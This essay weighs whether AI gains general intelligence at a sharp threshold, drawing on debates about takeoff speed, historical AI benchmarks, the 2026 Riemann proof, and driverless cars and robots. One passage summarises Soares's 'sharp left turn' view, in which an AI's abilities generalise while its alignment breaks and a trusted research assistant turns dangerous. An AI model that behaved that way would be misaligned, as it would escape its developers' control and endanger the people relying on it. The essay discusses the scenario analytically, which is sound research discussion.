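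Deutsch defended the need for generality in Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that specialised systems are more efficient, and that hoping ChatGPT will eventually drive is the wrong approach because driving takes different knowledge and kinds of inference. Deutsch pointed out that washing machines used to have custom circuits but now contain general-purpose chips, which became cheaper. Pinker answered that nobody should play video games on a washing machine. Deutsch also argued that we can't tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require. In 1900 nobody would have guessed that the properties of uranium would help produce plentiful electricity, and a machine incapable of thinking about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker could see why an inventive machine would need no constraints on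 its knowledge, but asked why it would need none on its goals. Deutsch replied that a creative system has to choose between conflicting goals, and will reach a dead end if it can't change its values.

Deutsch granted that a universal computer comes with almost no knowledge built in, and that creating the knowledge for each task is the real problem. This weakens the link between universality and a shared threshold. An AGI might in principle be able to learn both driving and alignment research, yet take far longer to learn one than the other. People vary in the same way. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked Deutsch how everyone could be a universal explainer when, by the host's figures, more than a fifth of American adults cannot do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch could answer that anyone who has learned to speak has the ability, since he thinks children learn language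 by guessing and criticising. But then someone could have the ability and still perform very poorly at most tasks.

### Skills that improve together

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argues, without relying on a switch, that good capabilities form something like a well into which systems slide. In his view, many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A simple logical structure underlies these lessons, just as arithmetic underlies particular facts about adding and dividing bags of apples. A system that learns this structure gets better in many fields at once, including fields it never trained in. Humans, for example, reached the Moon without evolution having selected them for rocket engineering.

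Soares calls the point when abilities spread this way a "sharp left turn". He expects it to bring mastery of fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He also thinks it will break the system's alignment, because nothing similar draws its goals towards what its developers want. An AI research assistant that had behaved well until then could become dangerous just as it became most useful.

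But even if all of a system's abilities improve at the same rate, it will manage the easy tasks before the hard ones. Soares also allows for degrees. He thinks a system need not progress far to do impressive things, and that people have not progressed very far themselves.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any such simple structure accounts for most of what minds can do. In 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson sees the human brain as a collection of rich, well-honed modules, and expects software to rival it only slowly, as programmers accumulate tools and tricks. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he cites a large literature finding that most of the value in innovation usually comes from many small innovations. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, notes published by the research group AI Impacts,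 he says citations show the same pattern, since no academic field advances mainly through a few outstanding papers. He therefore thinks a small team is unlikely to find one big improvement in AI architecture and race ahead of everyone else. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces Hanson's description of this scenario in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

This evidence gives a reasonable starting point, but it does not refute Soares's view that intelligence is unlike most other things people have improved. Hanson also told AI Impacts that AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks much too long.

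Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. Innovation is lumpy if a few big discoveries produce most of the progress. Tasks are lumpy if one system has to cover many of them. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that tasks are not lumpy, because separate AI services could each do a narrow job. The threshold claim is about tasks, so it could be true even if Hanson is right about innovation. For example, a hundred small discoveries could all go into one system that then learns many tasks at once.

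### What chimpanzees show

The main evidence for a threshold comes from comparing people with other apes. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch argued that the information needed for general intelligence must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He thought it plausible that AGI was a single idea away, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". Soares notes that people, using machines, far outdo all other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists the comparison between people and other apes among the reasons to expect a jump, though large jumps in technology are rare.

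Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, answered this argument in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes him as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. His argument, as *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* explains it, is that evolution selects for fitness in the current environment, not for intelligence. Chimpanzees gained little from being slightly better at science or technology, so evolution barely selected for either, and so it is unsurprising that fairly simple changes made a large difference later. AI developers, however, try to make their systems useful at every stage. They should therefore find such changes much sooner, and an AI at the "chimpanzee" stage should already be able to do a good deal of valuable work.

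*Continuing the takeoffs debate* critically examines this "changing selection pressures" argument, though its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. As a reply to *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* points out, simple, powerful changes to chimpanzees probably existed, and the disagreement is over whether AI developers would overlook such changes. Soares anticipated objections like Christiano's, including that natural selection was not a very intelligent optimiser, but chose not to argue the point further. Christiano's argument is stronger as long as developers can measure what they are trying to improve. If generality is a by-product that no test detects until late, they could miss it as evolution did.

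Deutsch's own account of prehistory also makes the comparison less helpful to the argument for a threshold. He believes that early people could already think creatively, but lived in cultures that suppressed new ideas and used their creativity to copy their elders, so they made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. The records for airspeed and cargo came long after the change in brains, so a threshold in how minds work need not produce a sudden jump in what they achieve.

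In the comments on *OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, Elverlin also used chimpanzees to support his bet that AI would spend no more than three months able to write a book comparable to *Superintelligence* but unable to drive from New York to San Francisco. He guessed that an exceptionally able and well-trained chimpanzee might have a 0.1% chance of making the drive, but that no chimpanzee could ever write anything comparable to the book.

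The comparison supports the bet because it makes the drive look easier. For the same reason, it counts against his definition of AGI-completeness, under which such tasks are equally difficult. If c(T, r) is again the capability needed to handle a fraction r of cases, the chimpanzee would be above c(driving, 0.001) but below c(book, r) for every r greater than zero. There may well be a threshold between chimpanzees and authors, but an occasional lucky drive doesn't require crossing it. Driving reliably could still require general intelligence, since succeeding once in a thousand attempts is far from reliable.

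### Order and spacing

These pictures lead to different expectations about which abilities AI will gain first and how far apart they will come.

| Picture | Order | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| General planner as a switch | Familiar tasks first, original research and open-ended scheming only after the switch | Many abilities close together once the planner is strong |
| Jump to universal explanation | New explanations only after the jump | Depends on how quickly the AGI acquires knowledge |
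| Capabilities well | Easier tasks first, then many fields at once | Narrow once the slide begins |
| Many separate parts | Each task when its own parts are good enough | Wide and irregular |
| Continuous progress under optimisation | Tasks that developers work on, in weaker versions first | No large jumps, but possibly short gaps |

Only the switch directly rules out an AI that does original alignment research without being dangerous. The gradual pictures allow for such an AI but don't predict it. If abilities depend on what developers optimise for, a company that trains hard for alignment research might get that ability early, but another might train just as hard for hacking. Gradual progress should at least give some warning, because a weaker version of each ability comes before the strong one, but the warning may be short. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes Christiano's version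 of continuous progress as much faster than any mainstream view. Even without a jump, the two abilities could arrive within months of each other.

### Where language models fit

Large language models learned translation, programming, literary analysis and much else mostly by learning to predict text, without anyone building a separate module for each. This looks more like Soares's well than Hanson's collection of parts. Hanson's account of innovation has more support, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. Others credit most of the improvement to computing power, but developers can also add that gradually.

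The skills are uneven, however. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) describes the economist Joshua Gans's model of "artificial jagged intelligence", in which a system does very well on one prompt and is confidently wrong on another that differs only slightly. A switch that made a system competent at everything would not leave such gaps. The gaps also fit poorly with Christiano's view, if developers were optimising equally for both prompts. They fit Soares's view more easily, since it requires only a broad rise in ability.

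To explain the combination of breadth and gaps, Ruthenis proposed that language models contain a huge tree of ready-made problem-solving modules. On this account, a model told that a variable with a nonsense name equals −1 puts the name and the number into a template it already has. Templates for solving equations are higher up the tree, and templates for mathematical reasoning in general are above those. Training creates new modules, but the finished model cannot, so in his view it lacks general intelligence however widely it performs. He conceded that a large enough tree might eventually amount to full generality, though he expected this route to be extremely inefficient. If so, abilities could approach the general level one module at a time, without an abrupt switch to general intelligence.

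He also judged in 2023 that language models' ideas were "stale" and less creative than an average person's. That is no longer true of the best models. Someone who holds his view today has to say either that these models have crossed the threshold or that original work does not require crossing it. The models may have crossed it as "weak" AGIs, but then useful systems can exist before the general planner takes over. Saying that original work does not require crossing it means giving up his argument against automating alignment research. OpenAI's "research intern", which carries out well-defined projects while people do most of the high-level planning, is also hard to reconcile with a sharp threshold, unless none of its results count as new.

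Whether general intelligence arrives at a threshold is hard to settle by watching what models do. Ruthenis thought that inventing a new field of science on request would be definitive proof of AGI, but that a system able to do so would already be too powerful to control. Soares said that he might change his mind if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence or saw AI pass certain capability levels without a sharp left turn, but he could not specify the levels. Deutsch rejects ordinary software tests for AGI but has accepted one demanding example. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reported on a public conversation on 24 September 2025 in which Altman suggested that models like GPT might solve quantum gravity within a few years. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having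 your own story*, Deutsch agreed that he would be convinced if a future model did so and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer.

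## Tasks once thought to need general intelligence, and what solved them

The threshold claim can also be checked against history. If a set of hard tasks all require AGI, no narrow system should have managed any of them, and they should all have become possible at about the same time. Since at least 1960, researchers have been naming tasks they thought required general intelligence, and machines can now do many of them.

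### Chess and translation

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", which might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters.

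Chess turned out not to require general intelligence, and for a long time generality did not help much either. As late as June 2025, an engineer reported that ChatGPT had lost badly to a 1979 chess program for the Atari games console.

Translation is a less clear case. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had organised the first conference on machine translation, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy who finds his toy box. Readers know that a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen, so they take "pen" to mean a playpen. Bar-Hillel thought a program would need a universal encyclopedia to make such judgements, and he considered the idea of supplying one absurd.

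Machine translation was solved gradually. Google offered free translation by statistical methods from 2006 and switched to neural networks in 2016. Both were narrow systems that only translated. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its Chinese–English system matched professional translators on news stories, but Samuel Läubli and colleagues soon found that raters preferred the human versions when they read whole documents instead of single sentences. By 2024 general language models were among the best entrants in the field's annual competition, and they easily translate Bar-Hillel's sentence about the toy box. Narrow systems were the first to translate usefully, but the kind of translation Bar-Hillel had in mind came with models that had learned from text something like the encyclopedic knowledge he said it required.

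Translation also comes closest to meeting Chow's definition of AI-completeness, because methods developed for it carried over to many other tasks. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation.

### Object recognition and CAPTCHAs

The Jargon File listed human-level vision as AI-complete, and recognising objects was on Elverlin's list. The main test was ImageNet's annual competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. In 2012 a neural network got 15.3% wrong, against 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2015 the best network got 3.6% wrong, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised, even though these networks could only label photographs.

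But ImageNet is easier than vision in general. In 2019 researchers photographed household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, such as a chair lying on its back, and found that leading networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet. Narrow systems matched people on typical photographs well before they could handle unusual ones.

CAPTCHAs are the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Von Ahn and colleagues proposed building them from hard AI problems, so that either the puzzle would protect websites or a program that broke it would solve an AI problem. They claimed that the problems were hard, but not that they needed general intelligence. Programs without general intelligence broke one type after another. In 2003 a program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik read a simple distorted-word puzzle correctly 92% of the time. About ten years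 later, a Google network built to read house numbers in street photographs solved the hardest distorted text in Google's own CAPTCHA with 99.8% accuracy. In 2024 researchers in Zurich solved every picture puzzle they tried in its successor, using an ordinary object detector with some extra training on traffic scenes.

### Winograd schemas

Winograd schemas test common sense through pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such sentences as a test in 2011, hoping that a machine could not pass without something we would call thinking.

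Guessing gets half the answers right. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), no system beat chance on the original 285 examples until 2018, when one scored 57.1%. A year later the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1%, close to human performance. Two of the researchers who had developed the test with Levesque helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022).

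RoBERTa is hard to classify as narrow or general because it learned from a huge range of text, but its developers then trained it further on puzzles like those in the test. In 2020 GPT-3 scored 88.3% without that extra training, although OpenAI found that some of the test sentences were in GPT-3's training text.

### The five-minute Turing test

Yampolskiy argued that the Turing test is AI-complete because a judge can ask anything. In 1950, Turing guessed that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of questioning.

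Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages. They instructed some of the language models to play a shy 19-year-old who used slang and mostly replied in fewer than five words. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

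| System | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

An interrogator who cannot tell the human from the machine will choose the machine half the time. With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than that in both groups, so people found it more convincing than the real humans. It clearly passed, but Turing's bar was low. He expected machines to fool judges 30% of the time, and ELIZA, a program with no understanding, came within seven points of that.

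The interrogators also made little use of their freedom to ask anything. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems rather than measuring intelligence directly. The test GPT-4.5 passed is therefore much easier than the one in Yampolskiy's argument. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would, by 2029, pass a harder version in which judges interview each candidate for two hours.

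### Research mathematics

Ruthenis thought that inventing a new field of mathematics requires the general planner. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that his colleagues prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

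AI's results in 2025 were more modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried 67 problems on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic scorer keeps the best. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have reached any one of these results in a few months.

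On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results on open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an "internal frontier model" produced them, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results each came from one prompt to one AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 results from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI listed 63% of the results as full solutions, and 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of the results within four days.

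The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to n stays within roughly √n of a simple estimate. In August 2026 an unreleased research version of Claude tried to prove it and failed. The model did improve a longstanding lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude for months. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent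 checkers had accepted the proof.

Two weeks later, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that, according to the papers, a space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space would disprove the conjecture. A separate build report records that Lean accepted the central theorem.

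Claude is a general language model that people also use for programming, writing and much else. OpenAI said in October that it was working towards releasing its model, but did not say whether it had specialised the model for mathematics.

The psychologist Gary Marcus denies that the Riemann proof shows much generality. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he argues that Claude needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that the work relied on Lean and its library of formal mathematics, which are of little use in biology or business. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory. His point about guidance is fair for this proof, but less so for October's results, most of which took a single prompt. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Lean can check an argument but a model had to find it, and that model can also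 hold a conversation and translate.

Marcus's best point is that mathematics, unlike most fields, has a reliable automatic test of success. Yudkowsky agrees about the cause but draws a different conclusion. He expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If both are right about the cause, the order in which AI solves tasks depends on how easily developers can check the answers as well as on how much intelligence the tasks need.

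### Two readings of the record

| Task | Who linked it to general intelligence | When machines managed it | What managed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship chess | Hofstadter, 1979 | 1997 | Narrow system |
| Translation | Bar-Hillel, 1960 (encyclopedic knowledge) | Useful from 2006, high quality by 2024 | Narrow systems, then general models |
| Object recognition | Jargon File, 1991 | 2015, on typical photographs | Narrow systems |
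| CAPTCHAs | Nobody explicitly; designers called them hard | 2003 to 2024, type by type | Narrow systems |
| Winograd schemas | Levesque, 2011 | 2019 | General model with narrow extra training |
| Five-minute Turing test | Turing, 1950; Yampolskiy, 2012 | 2025 | General model with a persona |
| Famous open problems in mathematics | Ruthenis, 2023 (for new fields) | 2026 | General model with an expert (Riemann); internal OpenAI model (October results) |

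Each of these successes can be read as showing that the task was never AGI-complete. That reading is plainly right for chess, typical photographs and CAPTCHAs, because systems that could do nothing else managed these tasks. The threshold claim therefore fails for any family of tasks that includes them.

The inference is much weaker for mathematics. We can conclude that the Riemann hypothesis did not need AGI only if we assume that Claude, with Alpöge's help, was not AGI. Assuming this about every successful system makes the first reading true by definition, since no task that a machine has done could then count as AGI-complete. We need a separate measure of generality, such as the range of other things the same system can do. By that measure, Deep Blue scores almost nothing and current language models score highly, though they are uneven.

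The language tasks fit the other reading, in which hard tasks share one difficulty threshold and so are solved at around the same time. Machines made little progress on Bar-Hillel's problem for decades. Then, between 2019 and 2026, large language models solved Winograd schemas, produced high-quality translations, passed the five-minute Turing test and solved famous mathematical problems.

But even if one system can do many tasks, those tasks may have very different thresholds, so we need to compare when each first became possible. RoBERTa could handle Winograd schemas in 2019, six years before a model passed the Turing test. Language models began to settle well-known open problems only in May 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

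The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, which amounts to about 16,000-fold in seven years. If capability rises with computing power, these thresholds could be far apart.

Still, one method, training large networks on text and then on tasks with feedback, produced systems for all of these tasks, whereas nobody could have turned Deep Blue into a translator. This evidence fits Soares's picture, in which skills improve together and the easier tasks are solved first, but it doesn't require the tasks to be equally difficult.

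### Do the standards move?

AI researchers have long complained that whenever a machine succeeds at a task, people decide the task never needed intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a version of this complaint, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Hofstadter later changed his own mind about chess in this way. In 1996, after Deep Blue first won a game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

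I would be unfair to call this cheating.

Hofstadter had claimed that beating the best chess players would take general intelligence, but he gave up that view after Deep Blue contradicted it. He has also changed his mind in the other direction, saying in 2023 that progress in language models was making some of his core beliefs collapse.

Critics of the Winograd test also had evidence that high scores on it overstated models' common sense. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built a much larger set of similar puzzles and filtered out those that a program could solve from word associations alone. The best models scored at most 79% on the new set, while people scored 94%. The complaint that critics keep moving the standard is stronger when a critic accepts a test in advance, then rejects the result without naming anything the system still can't do.

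Some objections to the Riemann proof concern a different standard altogether. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), protested that such work puts technical validity above understanding, and that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the proof. The written version is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Alpöge first gave a figure of more than 250,000, which Marcus repeated, but later said it was a joke.)

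Mathematicians made similar complaints in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by having a computer check well over a thousand cases, so they did not invent this demand after a machine had met an earlier one. People can also want an explanation without doubting the result. On the day of the announcement, Aaronson (2026) bet in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would stand, but he expected mathematicians to be satisfied only once they could reconstruct its ideas for themselves, which he thought would probably take years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already unpacked the proof of that weaker result.

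### Which predictions people remember

A list of solved tasks leaves out every task that machines still can't do, so it can't show what share of supposedly AGI-complete tasks really need less than AGI. The list is also skewed because people retell predictions that clearly failed, such as Hofstadter's. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the opposite mistake in 1958, when they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A list of forecasts like theirs would suggest that hard tasks take much longer to solve than experts expect.

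Forecasts recorded in advance are more useful than remarks remembered afterwards. Williams reports that skilled forecasters had given AI a 10% chance of solving another of the Millennium problems, a set of famous problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. Both underestimated AI, but they were predicting dates, and AI can solve a problem earlier than expected whether or not the problem needs general intelligence.

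Developers may also create a selection problem by publicising whichever famous problems suit their models. Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis avoids this because it was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That makes it better evidence than a problem chosen afterwards. But Yudkowsky is relying on memory for how often people named it, and people who called it a warning sign were not necessarily arguing that it needs AGI.

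Unusually, OpenAI's October release included the number of problems the company had tried. The model produced results on about 9% of 4,000 open problems in mathematics. So even within one field, problems that people had failed to solve varied widely in difficulty for the same model.

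## Self-driving cars and robots as test cases

Unlike chess, translation and mathematics, three of the four problems on Elverlin's list (driving, working with people and self-replication) need machines that act in the physical world. Driving is by far the best documented of the three, because US companies must report their driverless cars' crashes, which can be compared with decades of human driving.

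### Why driving looked AI-complete

A driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow it. She can tell whether a man at the kerb is about to cross or waiting for a bus, and whether a sign saying "local traffic only" applies to her. These judgments depend on knowledge of people, language and customs. New situations keep turning up, so engineers can't write a rule for each one. People who call driving AI-complete argue that only a system with general understanding could cope with them all.

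A common source for the claim is an interview with Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, at the TED2022 conference. In the passage reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s TED Talk* (2022), Musk argued that people built roads for eyes and brains, so a computer needs cameras and neural networks to use them, and "you have to solve real-world AI". He did not mention AGI in that passage. He may have meant only that a system must see well and predict what other road users will do, which it could do without matching people at most cognitive tasks.

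Musk also said that self-driving had seen many "false dawns", when progress looked fast and then levelled off. But according to Torque News' *An Epic Conversation With Elon Musk, TED2022* (2022), he was confident that Tesla would solve the problem that year, by which he meant making an accident less likely than with an average driver. That standard is much easier to meet than coping with every situation, and another company has met it on some roads.

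### The record of driverless cars

That company is Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In September 2026, it gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in California, based on state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

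By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while average drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the front-to-rear crashes may include many in which somebody else ran into its car.

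Waymo chose these methods itself, and it had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported, but an independent study found a similar result for injuries. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports the study, in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit funded by US insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than people did, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The second figure varied widely by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

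These comparisons cover only some kinds of driving. Waymo's leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the cars' restriction to urban roads the company has already mapped as a limitation. All five cities have mild winters, so the figures provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. Engineers call these cars Level 4, meaning that they do all the driving without supervision under certain conditions. IIHS notes that there are no Level 5 cars, which would do so under all conditions.

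Remote staff can also advise a car that is stuck, though they do not steer it. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, describes the result as highly automated but "not autonomous driving". This kind of help works best when cars need it at different times. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some first sent remote staff a request to confirm, and so many requests arrived at once that cars stood in the road waiting for answers. Waymo suspended the service.

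Freeways have caused more persistent trouble. Waymo began taking passengers on them in California in November 2025, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had the service. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, then made corrections and resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

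People who called driving AI-complete had situations involving roadworks and police officers in mind. The cars are much safer than human drivers on ordinary streets, but they still make mistakes that few human drivers would make, even after engineers have tried to correct them. Here c(driving, r) is again the capability needed to handle a fraction r of situations. Waymo has reached a high r on city streets, but nobody has shown that any system is close to r = 1.

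### Inside a driverless car

Whether this counts as a success for a narrow system depends on what does the driving. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components that process what these sensors detect:

- A *sensor fusion encoder* combines data from all three kinds of sensor over time and picks out the objects around the car. It is built for speed.
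- A *driving vision-language model* interprets camera images more slowly. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and then on driving data, so that it can apply Gemini's knowledge of the world to rare situations.

Slides Waymo presented in 2026 show both feeding into a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and produces the car's driving actions.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that the fast component is needed because "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Waymo (2026) explained in August that vision-language models are too slow for this and judge space too poorly, so the company uses them for high-level "hints". These models are good at the things that once made driving look AI-complete. In Vanhoucke's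 talk *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, for example, one works out from a parking sign whether a driver may stop there at four o'clock on a Wednesday.

Other companies rely more heavily on a single network. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" systems, which turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo tried this too and found that a purely end-to-end system could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but it also has far more driverless miles than its rivals.

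Today's Waymo car is therefore a narrow system that contains a model derived from a general one. Earlier versions were narrower. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and Google did not release Gemini until December 2023. Waymo's researchers found that over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, up to October 2023, the rate of injury crashes was about 80% lower than for human drivers. So a system that could only drive was already safer than people on the streets where it operated. General models have since helped with rare situations, where general knowledge should matter most.

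### Robots that work with people

Elverlin's phrase "robots collaborating with humans" could describe very simple abilities or very advanced ones. Factories have used collaborative robot arms since about 2008. These arms can work beside people without a cage because they move slowly and stop when they touch something. They understand nothing about the people around them, so if this counts as collaboration, narrow systems achieved it long ago.

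Most people who call the problem AGI-complete presumably have in mind a robot that can join in with whatever someone is doing. Helping to cook dinner, for example, involves understanding half-finished requests, noticing what the other person needs next, and keeping out of the way. The most useful trials so far have tested an intermediate ability, doing human jobs in places built for people.

Robots can do some repetitive jobs in factories and warehouses. The company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts during an eleven-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Its target was to place over 99% of parts correctly on each shift. The robots' forearms broke more often than any other part. Around the same time, Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, had moved more than 100,000 boxes at a warehouse in Georgia, but it worked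 in an area that people had to stay out of. In both trials, the robots mostly took over a task rather than sharing it with people.

Homes are harder because every kitchen is different. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence built a robot controller on top of a vision-language model, and robots using it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in houses that were not in the training data. A later version, which learned from its own mistakes, made espresso drinks for 13 hours and roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks. Performance was much worse across a wide range of long chores. The winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with 50 simulated household tasks, scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished work.

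Robots have been improving quickly, so these results are better read as a minimum for what they can do in late 2026. The results still show that a task's difficulty for people is a poor predictor of its difficulty for machines. Language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the same year that the best entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge scored 26% on chores that most adults can do. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in the 1980s. He thought that skills such as seeing and grasping feel easy only because evolution has refined them for so long.

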